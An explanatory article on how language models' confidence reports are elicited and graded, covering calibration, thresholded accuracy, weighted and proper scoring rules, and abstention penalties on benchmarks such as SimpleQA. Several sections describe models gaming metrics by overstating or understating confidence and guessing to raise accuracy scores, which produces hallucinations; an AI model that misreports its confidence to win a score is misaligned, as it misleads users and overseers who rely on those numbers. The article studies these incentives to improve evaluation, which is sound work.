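# What accuracy metrics hide when grading language model confidence reports

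## What is a confidence report, and what would it mean to grade one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it answers a question, it can also state a probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is correct. This probability is called a confidence report. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital and add "0.97". A reader can use that number to decide whether to look the answer up, and software can use it to decide whether to pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Both uses depend on the number being related to how often the model is right, so researchers grade confidence reports by comparing them with whether the answers were correct. They took many of their grading methods from meteorology, where forecasters have given probabilities of rain for about a century.

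### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a confidence report is to ask the model for one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a prompt that requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and recorded the number the model wrote after its guess. Other researchers ask in a follow-up message, request a percentage, or offer a list of labels from "certain" to "no idea". Asking works with any model, even if researchers can see only its text, and it adds only a few words of output. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) counts these as the method's main advantages, but also found that the quality of the numbers depends heavily on how the model is asked.

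Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking the model to state it. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Raw token probabilities depend on an answer's wording as well as its factual content, so "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" will usually get different probabilities even though they are equally right.

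Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem. Matta and colleagues put each question to the model 16 times, with some randomness in its output, and used a language model to judge which answers meant the same thing. If 12 of the 16 agree, the confidence in that answer is 0.75. Sampling methods take about ten times as much computation, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026).

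Lastly, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way from question to answer. Researchers often train it to predict whether the answer will be correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about treating a successful probe as evidence that the model "knows" something. The paper reports on probes trained to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, probes trained on the early layers usually did no better than a crude classifier given only the words of the question.

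These methods don't all measure the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and probes across five small open models, and found that stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the answer's token probabilities explained only about 5% of the variation in stated confidence.

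Each signal also changes with how researchers measure it. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They then let the models either answer the same questions, for one point if right and minus two if wrong, or pass for zero. At 90% confidence, answering earns an expected 0.7 points, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher. Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only the text before them, the average token score rose from 0.149 after the question alone to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

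Stated numbers are the main subject from here on, because they are what a user actually sees. The other signals come in for comparison.

### Right, wrong, and how often

Grading a confidence report also requires a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the standard metrics require only a confidence number and a label for each question. The label comes from a grading rule, which can be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic gradings. The people agreed with 195, and the other five were all correct mathematical answers that the software had marked wrong because of their formatting. A report of 0.95 on one of those answers would look overconfident only because of the grading error. The label must also belong to the same answer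 as the number. The two don't match if a researcher measures the model's confidence in the textbook answer but grades the answer the model gave.

The base rate is the share of all questions in a test that the model answers correctly. The chance of being right is a finer notion and harder to define, because any single answer is either right or wrong, and it isn't obvious what a report of 0.7 would describe. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate two possible targets. The ideal report is always 0 or 1 if the target is the particular answer, but if the target is the model's ability on the question, the ideal report is the share of correct answers it would give if asked the same question endlessly. Here, the chance of being right means the share of the model's answers to a given kind of question that are correct. The narrowest kind is a single question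 asked repeatedly.

### The weather forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that rain falls on 30% of the days that got a 0.3, on 80% of the days that got a 0.8, and so on. Suppose it rains on three days in ten and the forecaster announces 0.3 every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use them to decide which days to carry an umbrella. They lack informativeness, the extent to which forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones.

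The numbers come from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist whose method of grading probabilities is now called the Brier score. Brier noted that if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who can't tell one day from another should forecast 0.3 every day. He also showed the opposite failing in a series of 85 real forecasts. Rain followed about 7% of the forecasts below 0.2 and only half of those at 0.8 or above. That forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones and mainly needed to adjust the probabilities assigned to them.

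Language models show the same split between ranking and scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies a model that predicts world events. Predictions to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. A probe on the model's activations ranked the predictions about as well as these stated probabilities did, but its probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies.

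Matta and colleagues add that calibration always depends on the set of questions as well as the reports. The forecaster who announces 0.3 all year may be calibrated over the year but badly miscalibrated in both the wet and dry seasons. Similarly, a model can be calibrated on a benchmark (a standard test set) but badly miscalibrated on its medical questions.

### Five reporters

An invented example lets us compare grades exactly. A model answers 100 questions, getting 45 of the 50 easy ones right and 15 of the 50 hard ones. Its chance of being right is 0.9 on an easy question and 0.3 on a hard one, and its overall accuracy, the base rate, is 60%. Five reporters each attach confidence reports to these same 100 answers.

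| Reporter | Report on each easy question | Report on each hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Extreme | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Hedger | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sure | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The reporters don't change the answers, so any difference in grade comes from the confidence numbers they give. None of them knows which five easy questions were answered wrong, and at most they can tell easy questions from hard ones.

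Honest is the natural choice for the best grade, since 0.9 and 0.3 are exactly the chances of being right. Extreme and Hedger separate easy from hard exactly as Honest does, so a user who only wants to know which answers to double-check first would do equally well with any of the three. A user who reads the numbers as probabilities would be misled by Extreme and Hedger. Five of the answers that Extreme marks 0.99 are wrong, and 15 of those it marks 0.01 are right. Hedger's 0.51 and 0.49 are so close that the difference looks like noise, even though it separates answers with a 0.9 chance of being right from answers with a 0.3 chance.

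Flat reports 0.6 on every question, like the forecaster who gives the same number every morning. That number is correct on average, but a user can't learn anything from it about a particular question. Sure is slightly overconfident on easy questions and wildly overconfident on hard ones, somewhat like the small models that gave 90 or more to nearly everything. If a metric gives any of these four the same grade as Honest, a model graded by it has no incentive to report like Honest instead of like that one.

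The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways for a forecast to be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgement (consistency), match what happened (quality), or help somebody make a better decision (value). A forecast can be good in one of these ways and not in another. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but has very little value. The "Honest" column is named for its quality, because its numbers match the frequencies, though the word also suggests consistency. A table of outcomes cannot show whether a real model's numbers are consistent in Murphy's sense, that is, whether they match some judgement inside the model.

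### From base model to assistant

Confidence reports may change as a model goes through training. Developers first train a model only to predict text, using an enormous amount of it. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so asking it for a confidence report is awkward. Ghosh and colleagues gave one base model five confidence labels to choose from, and it used essentially only the most and least certain, so they had to drop its stated confidence from the comparison.

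All training after that is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards instead of imitation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it, people rank alternative outputs, developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people rank whole replies, the reward for a stated probability depends on what they happen to think of it.

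Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preference with a test of correctness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code as typical uses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose this method because a program could check every task in their training set, so they didn't need a reward model whose errors might have obscured the training signal. If the program checks only the answer, a right answer with a reported confidence of 0.4 gets the same reward as a right answer with 0.99.

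Developers can train a model's confidence reports directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as applying a proper scoring rule to the stated number, meaning a rule that gives the best average score when the model states its true chance of being right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

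### Judge or target

A metric used as a reward can change the reports it grades, while a metric computed once on a finished model only measures how good its reports are. Meteorologists ran into this difference early. Brier complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. The psychologist Yates later argued that a rule needs to be proper if it rewards the forecaster, but not if it only describes how well a collection of forecasts matched events.

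Selection can make a metric an optimisation target even when no training run uses it. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of twenty versions of a model is optimising the score, though less efficiently than by training on it. So is a company that tries to top a public leaderboard. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. It asks models for their confidence and publishes a calibration error, but it ranks them by accuracy, so better confidence reports don't improve a model's rank. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the releases, and found no calibration results.

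Adding a confidence metric to the ranking would fix that only if the metric is good. Suppose a metric gives the highest grade to Flat, which reports 0.6 on all hundred questions. A person judging a finished model can see that the reports are identical and discount the grade. Nobody makes that check during training, which pushes the model toward whatever scores well. Repeating one number is probably much easier to learn than telling easy questions from hard ones, so training on this metric could produce a model like Flat.

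## What does thresholded accuracy leave out?

Thresholded accuracy is the simplest grade for confidence reports. The grader picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and treats any report above it as a prediction that the answer is right and any report below it as a prediction that it is wrong. Thresholded accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

At a cut-off of 0.5, Honest's 0.9 on each of the 50 easy questions counts as a yes, which matches the 45 right answers. Its 0.3 on each of the 50 hard questions counts as a no, which matches the 35 wrong answers. Honest therefore scores 80%. Extreme's 0.99 and 0.01 fall on the same sides of the cut-off, as do Hedger's 0.51 and 0.49, so both also score 80%. Flat's and Sure's reports all count as a yes, so they match only the 60 right answers and score 60%.

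The metric does reward telling easy questions from hard ones, but it gives Honest no credit over Extreme or Hedger.

### Only the side counts

Thresholded accuracy gives all reports on the same side of the cut-off the same expected score for a given answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, a report above the cut-off matches the outcome with probability p, and a report below it matches with probability 1 − p. For example, if p is 0.9 and the cut-off is 0.5, reports of 0.51, 0.9 and 0.99 all have an expected score of 0.9.

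A reporter gets the most matches by giving a number above the cut-off whenever p is more than a half and below it whenever p is less. At a cut-off of 0.5, an honest report always does this, so no other report does better, but any number on the same side of the cut-off does equally well. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes this score as proper but not strictly proper.

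A comparison of solar-flare forecasts shows how much thresholded accuracy can hide. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin were on the wrong side of 0.5 about equally often, 27.3% and 27.5% of the time. The log score, which has no upper limit on its penalty for confident errors, was 0.587 for Dublin and infinite for the Korean agency. An infinite score means that at least one forecast gave zero probability to something that then happened. Thresholded accuracy counts that error the same as a forecast of 0.49 on a day with a flare.

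### Cut-offs where honesty loses

A developer might well want a cut-off above 0.5, since an answer that is barely more likely right than wrong is a poor basis for action. But raising the cut-off makes the metric worse if a "yes" on a right answer and a "no" on a wrong answer still earn equal credit. If the cut-off is 0.8 and an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, an honest report of 0.6 counts as a "no", which matches 40% of the time. A report of 0.81 counts as a "yes", which matches 60% of the time, so the model gains 20 percentage points by overstating its confidence.

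The same thing happens for every chance between 0.5 and the cut-off. With a cut-off below 0.5 the incentive runs the other way, and a model gains by understating any chance between the cut-off and 0.5. The five reporters score as follows:

| Reporter | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Extreme | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Hedger | 60% | 80% | 40% |
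| Flat | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Sure | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With a threshold of 0.8, Flat scores 40% even though it reports exactly the base rate. It could raise its score to 60% by reporting 0.95 on everything, as Sure does. With a threshold of 0.2, Honest drops to 60% because a truthful report of 0.3 on a hard question now counts as a yes, while Extreme stays at 80%.

Keeping the cut-off secret, or varying it, doesn't solve the problem. Extreme scores 80% at every cut-off between 0.01 and 0.99. A model that reports nearly 1 whenever its chance of being right is above a half, and nearly 0 otherwise, gets the best possible expected score at almost any cut-off. Equal credit therefore favours exaggerated reports over honest ones whenever the cut-off can differ from 0.5.

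### Weighting the two errors

Thresholded accuracy is flawed because it treats both kinds of error equally. Someone who accepts an answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right must think that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, so the score should penalize the first error more. For a cut-off t, the score should subtract t for each wrong answer with confidence above the cut-off and 1 − t for each right answer with confidence below it.

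For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected charges are:

- report above the cut-off: t × (1 − p)
- report below the cut-off: (1 − t) × p

The expected penalty for a report above the cut-off, minus the expected penalty for one below it, is t − p. Reporting above the cut-off therefore has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is greater than t, which is also when an honest report would be above it. In the earlier example, where t is 0.8 and p is 0.6, the inflated report now has an expected penalty of 0.32 and the honest one 0.12.

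Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reach the same result from the decision-maker's perspective. They weight the two errors by c and 1 − c and prove that, for calibrated probabilities, the best cut-off is c. Ordinary thresholded accuracy is the special case where c is a half and the two errors count equally.

These are the total charges for the five reporters over the 100 questions, where lower is better:

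| Reporter | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Extreme | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Hedger | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Flat | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Sure | 8 | 20 | 32 |

No reporter beats Honest in any column, and Flat now does far better than Sure at 0.8. Many ties remain because the weighted score still depends only on which side of the cut-off a report falls on. At 0.2, four of the five reporters do equally well. Averaging the penalty over all cut-offs removes the ties and gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor.

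### The base-rate trap

If a model always says it is confident, its reports match all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, so its thresholded accuracy equals its base rate, the share of questions it answers correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can score 90% this way. That beats Honest's 80%, even though only Honest's reports help tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who compares two models by thresholded accuracy may mostly be comparing how good their answers are.

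A perfectly honest reporter can score no higher than one that always reports high confidence. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of being right on half its questions and a 0.85 chance on the rest. Its honest reports are all above the 0.5 threshold, so they score 90%, the same as reporting 0.99 every time. The difference between a 5% and a 15% risk of error matters to a user but doesn't affect the score.

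Accuracy can mislead whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) looks at language models that pick out relevant studies for literature reviews, where most candidates are irrelevant. One model, Gemma 7B, had an accuracy of 96.17% but found none of the relevant studies.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly reading-comprehension questions, and it got about 80% right. When asked to state a probability with each answer, the model gave one above 0.5 for practically every right answer and for 91% of the wrong ones. At the same cut-off, a probe trained on the model's activations accepted 76.1% of right answers and rejected 82.1% of wrong ones. These rates give a thresholded accuracy of about 82% for the stated probabilities and 77% for the probe.

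The ranking reverses when the scores are used to decide which answers to accept without review. Alves and Vermeersch wanted to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the accepted ones 95% accurate. They could accept 62.1% of all answers using the probe but none using the stated numbers, because no cut-off on the stated numbers met the 95% requirement.

The probe's poor showing is partly due to the 0.5 cut-off. The training method made the probe under-confident, so it rejected many answers that it ranked fairly high. With a lower cut-off, it accepted 85.5% of answers at 90% accuracy, which implies a thresholded accuracy of about 87%. A reporter can therefore score poorly because its numbers are uninformative or because they are on the wrong scale, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two. The study also covers only one small model, and a larger one may state more useful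 numbers.

Balanced accuracy, a common remedy for the trap, averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so accepting every answer scores 50% whatever the base rate. On the figures above, the stated numbers score about 55% and the probe 79%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the metric for choosing between automatic judges of model outputs. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026), a study of legal classification, instead uses AUROC, which needs no cut-off.

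However, using balanced accuracy to reward confidence reports also gives a model a reason to misreport its confidence. If 90% of answers are right, rejecting a wrong answer earns nine times as much as accepting a right one, because wrong answers are rarer. The model then does best by accepting an answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.9, the base rate. If a report below 0.5 counts as a rejection, the model gains by reporting less than 0.5 on an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

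### The same answer 190 times

Reducing a model's numeric output to yes or no can discard information. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether models can detect changes to their own computation. Ferrara gave eight open models questions from twelve benchmarks. Software altered the model's activations at one layer in some runs and altered nothing in the matching "sham" runs. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed and how confident it was.

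Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported no change in all 190 trials with a usable reply, which was right in the 96 sham trials and wrong in the 94 altered ones. Its yes-or-no answer therefore didn't distinguish the two kinds of trial, but its confidence partly did, averaging 0.858 when it was right and 0.620 when it was wrong. The AUROC was 0.647 (95% interval 0.577 to 0.719), meaning that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

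Both averages are above 0.5. If a model reported exactly 0.858 in every sham trial and exactly 0.620 in every altered one, the two numbers would separate right from wrong perfectly. But a cut-off of 0.5 would turn all 190 reports into a yes, for a thresholded accuracy of 51%. The real reports overlapped a lot, but a badly placed cut-off can lose the information in them in the same way.

Confidence separated right from wrong answers better than chance in only two of the eight models, a Qwen model and GLM-4-9B-0414 (AUROC 0.587). Ferrara singled these out as the two largest of eight estimates without correcting for the number of comparisons, and treats the Qwen result as established and the GLM result as only suggestive.

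It is also unclear what affected Qwen's confidence. Qwen gave the same answer every time, so it was right on every sham trial and wrong on every altered one. Altering the activations may have lowered the reported confidence directly, without the model assessing its answer. The reports were also not well calibrated, since confidence averaged about 0.74 on answers that were right half the time.

Other models' confidence reports may contain much less information for thresholding to discard. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 predictions by 13 models judging their own work. Average confidence was only 0.005 higher on correct judgements than on incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 model-dataset pairs, the model was more confident when it was wrong. Replacing thresholded accuracy with a finer metric would make the weakness of such reports easier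 to see, but it wouldn't make them useful.

### When a cut-off is the right measure

Many decisions are yes or no. For example, software that writes an entry into a patient's record must either save the entry or send it to a person for review. If the decision-maker knows how bad each kind of error is, the weighted score measures exactly what they care about.

Suppose a wrong entry costs $50 to fix, and a review costs $10 and always catches the error. Saving an entry without review is worthwhile when the expected cost of an error, $50 × (1 − p), is less than $10, so when p is above 0.8. Compared with reviewing only the wrong entries, saving a wrong entry wastes $40 and reviewing a right one wastes $10, the same four-to-one ratio as the weights 0.8 and 0.2. Over the 100 questions, relying on Honest's reports would waste $350, Flat's or Hedger's $600, and Sure's $1,600. These are the charges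 in the last column of the second table, multiplied by $50.

Unweighted thresholded accuracy is the right measure when the two errors are equally bad. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such a case in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Before each task, the model stated its probability of success and accepted or declined the contract. Declining a task it could have done meant forgoing $1, and accepting one it then failed meant losing $1, so the break-even probability was 0.5.

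The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, which was the ideal rate. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve, so the gain would not show up in a grade based only on ranking, as it does in one based on decisions.

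A user can also adjust the cut-off to suit the reporter. Someone who knows that Hedger's 0.51 means 0.9 can set the cut-off at 0.5 and make the same decisions as with Honest. But this adjustment depends on the questions staying similar. When Alves and Vermeersch moved their probe to six new datasets and kept its cut-off, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

The harder condition to meet is knowing how much harm each kind of error does. Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers, and more than half the papers used it. Cases where both kinds of error are equally harmful are surely much rarer. In prostate cancer screening, one of their examples, a missed cancer can kill and an unnecessary treatment can cause erectile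 dysfunction, but accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad.

Partial knowledge of the costs is still useful. Guidelines for preventive breast cancer treatment differ on how high a woman's risk should be before she takes the drug tamoxifen, with proposed thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, including one trained for a 2% cut-off. That model had the worst Brier score of the four but the lowest cost within the disputed range, so a doctor choosing by Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

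Meteorologists have long compared forecasts one cut-off at a time. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) traces the practice to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) applies it to next-day thunderstorm forecasts. The official forecasts did worse than an alternative called AutoFcst for users who act at a probability between 22% and 29%, and as well or better for everyone else. People who read a chatbot's confidence reports also have very different amounts at stake, and its developer seldom knows the confidence level at which any of them would act.

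## Does penalising wrong answers repair accuracy?

A model with low confidence can decline to answer, for example by responding "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. The choice between answering and abstaining works as a confidence report with only two values, because it shows only whether the model's confidence is high enough to answer. Abstentions are harder to grade than numerical confidence reports because there is no answer to mark, so graders can't tell whether the model would have been right.

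### Why guessing wins

Most tests of knowledge use plain accuracy, which is the model's base rate. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing would produce about ten right answers and 3,640 false birthdays, but only the right answers would count towards accuracy.

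Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better, which makes it a dominant strategy. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right, then at least one has a nonzero chance of being right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. They attribute the persistence of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, to this incentive.

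### The price of an error

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L), where L is the number of points an error loses. The model should therefore answer only when p is above 0.5 if L = 1, 0.75 if L = 3, and 0.9 if L = 9. The rule makes the same trade-off as the weighted version of thresholded accuracy, since giving a wrong answer lowers the score L times as much as withholding a right one.

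For the model from the earlier example, with its 50 easy questions (0.9) and 50 hard ones (0.3), the total score depends on which questions it answers:

| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Answer only easy questions | 45 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model scores 15 points lower if it withholds its bad guesses. With a penalty of L = 1 point per wrong answer, withholding them raises its score by 20 points. At L = 9, answering the easy questions scores no better than abstaining, because the model's accuracy on them, 0.9, is exactly the break-even threshold.

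A grader can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving partial credit of t for an abstention and zero for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its graders sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with few incorrect ones. But developers often quote only the accuracy. OpenAI published the full breakdown for two of its models, and the last three columns of the table below give new scores calculated from it, in points per 100 questions.

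| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappears once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of one point (L = 1), both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score higher. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46% of the time.

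### Where the wrong answers come from

Kalai and colleagues show that wrong answers first arise in the training of base models, even if all the training text is true. Their proof compares writing with the task of sorting an equal mixture of valid statements and random false ones. A statement is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If the model is calibrated, in the weak sense that it puts the right total probability on text above the cut-off, it makes errors in writing at least about twice as often as in sorting.

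Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one for a person it has never read about. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much of this knowledge a model lacks by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

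Fine-tuning can break this link by teaching the model to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), points out that a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to any question it didn't contain. Hallucinations are therefore avoidable, but developers have little reason to train for abstention if it lowers the scores people use to compare models.

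### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four well-known leaderboards to see how common that problem is. Nine mark responses only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests software repairs; and Humanity's Last Exam.

The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

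Kalai and colleagues examined a small sample of ten evaluations, which they chose for their influence. Some tests do reward abstention. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. But such tests seldom appear among the headline results, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more would help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. The team would rather change how those benchmarks are scored.

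### Putting the scoring in the question

Graders have long penalised errors, but usually without telling the model the penalty, so it has no basis for deciding when to abstain. The article's proposal is an "open rubric", which includes the scoring in each question. At L = 1, for example, the question would include the rule that right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, with an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. At L = 0, the instruction would be to make its best guess.

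Some human exams have penalised wrong answers or given credit for blanks, and stated this in their instructions. The 2025 preprint lists several Indian entrance exams, American mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the SAT as examples.

Stating the penalty also makes comparisons fairer. When the penalty is hidden, the result depends partly on how cautious each model happens to be, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. When it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold. The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for the ideal, in which a model given any stated threshold answers exactly those questions where its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Researchers can test for this by looking at right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

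Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison to see what a stated rubric would change. When the scoring was unstated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% right and o4-mini stayed about the same at 20.2%. o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right.

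### The consistency experiment

The article's main experiment tests whether a developer who relies on scores would adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. In this consistency check, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know".

The team tried the check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The code's notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) With the scoring unstated, the models' answers could not depend on the penalty, so the team collected them once and rescored them at each value of L. In the stated condition, the team added the scoring to every question, in the form of credit for abstaining. These are the average scores per question:

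| Model | Check? | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
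| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. But under stated scoring at L = 1, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

That comparison changes both the penalty and whether the model knows about it. The column for unstated scoring at L = 1 shows the effect of the penalty alone. The check still raises GPT-5's score there, from 0.05 to 0.28, so the penalty is enough to make the check worth adopting even when the model isn't told about it. The gap between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 44% to 14% with the check. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. By the same arithmetic, the check raises the score of all four models once the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

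Stating the penalty raised every model's score at L = 1, with or without the check. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helps at L = 0 once the scoring is open. But they had to use a different procedure there, because the models had instructions never to abstain. Instead, the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore show that a second attempt helps slightly, not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

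Without the check, all four models had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right, even though the question offered 0.75 of a point for not answering. In all cases but one, Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough.

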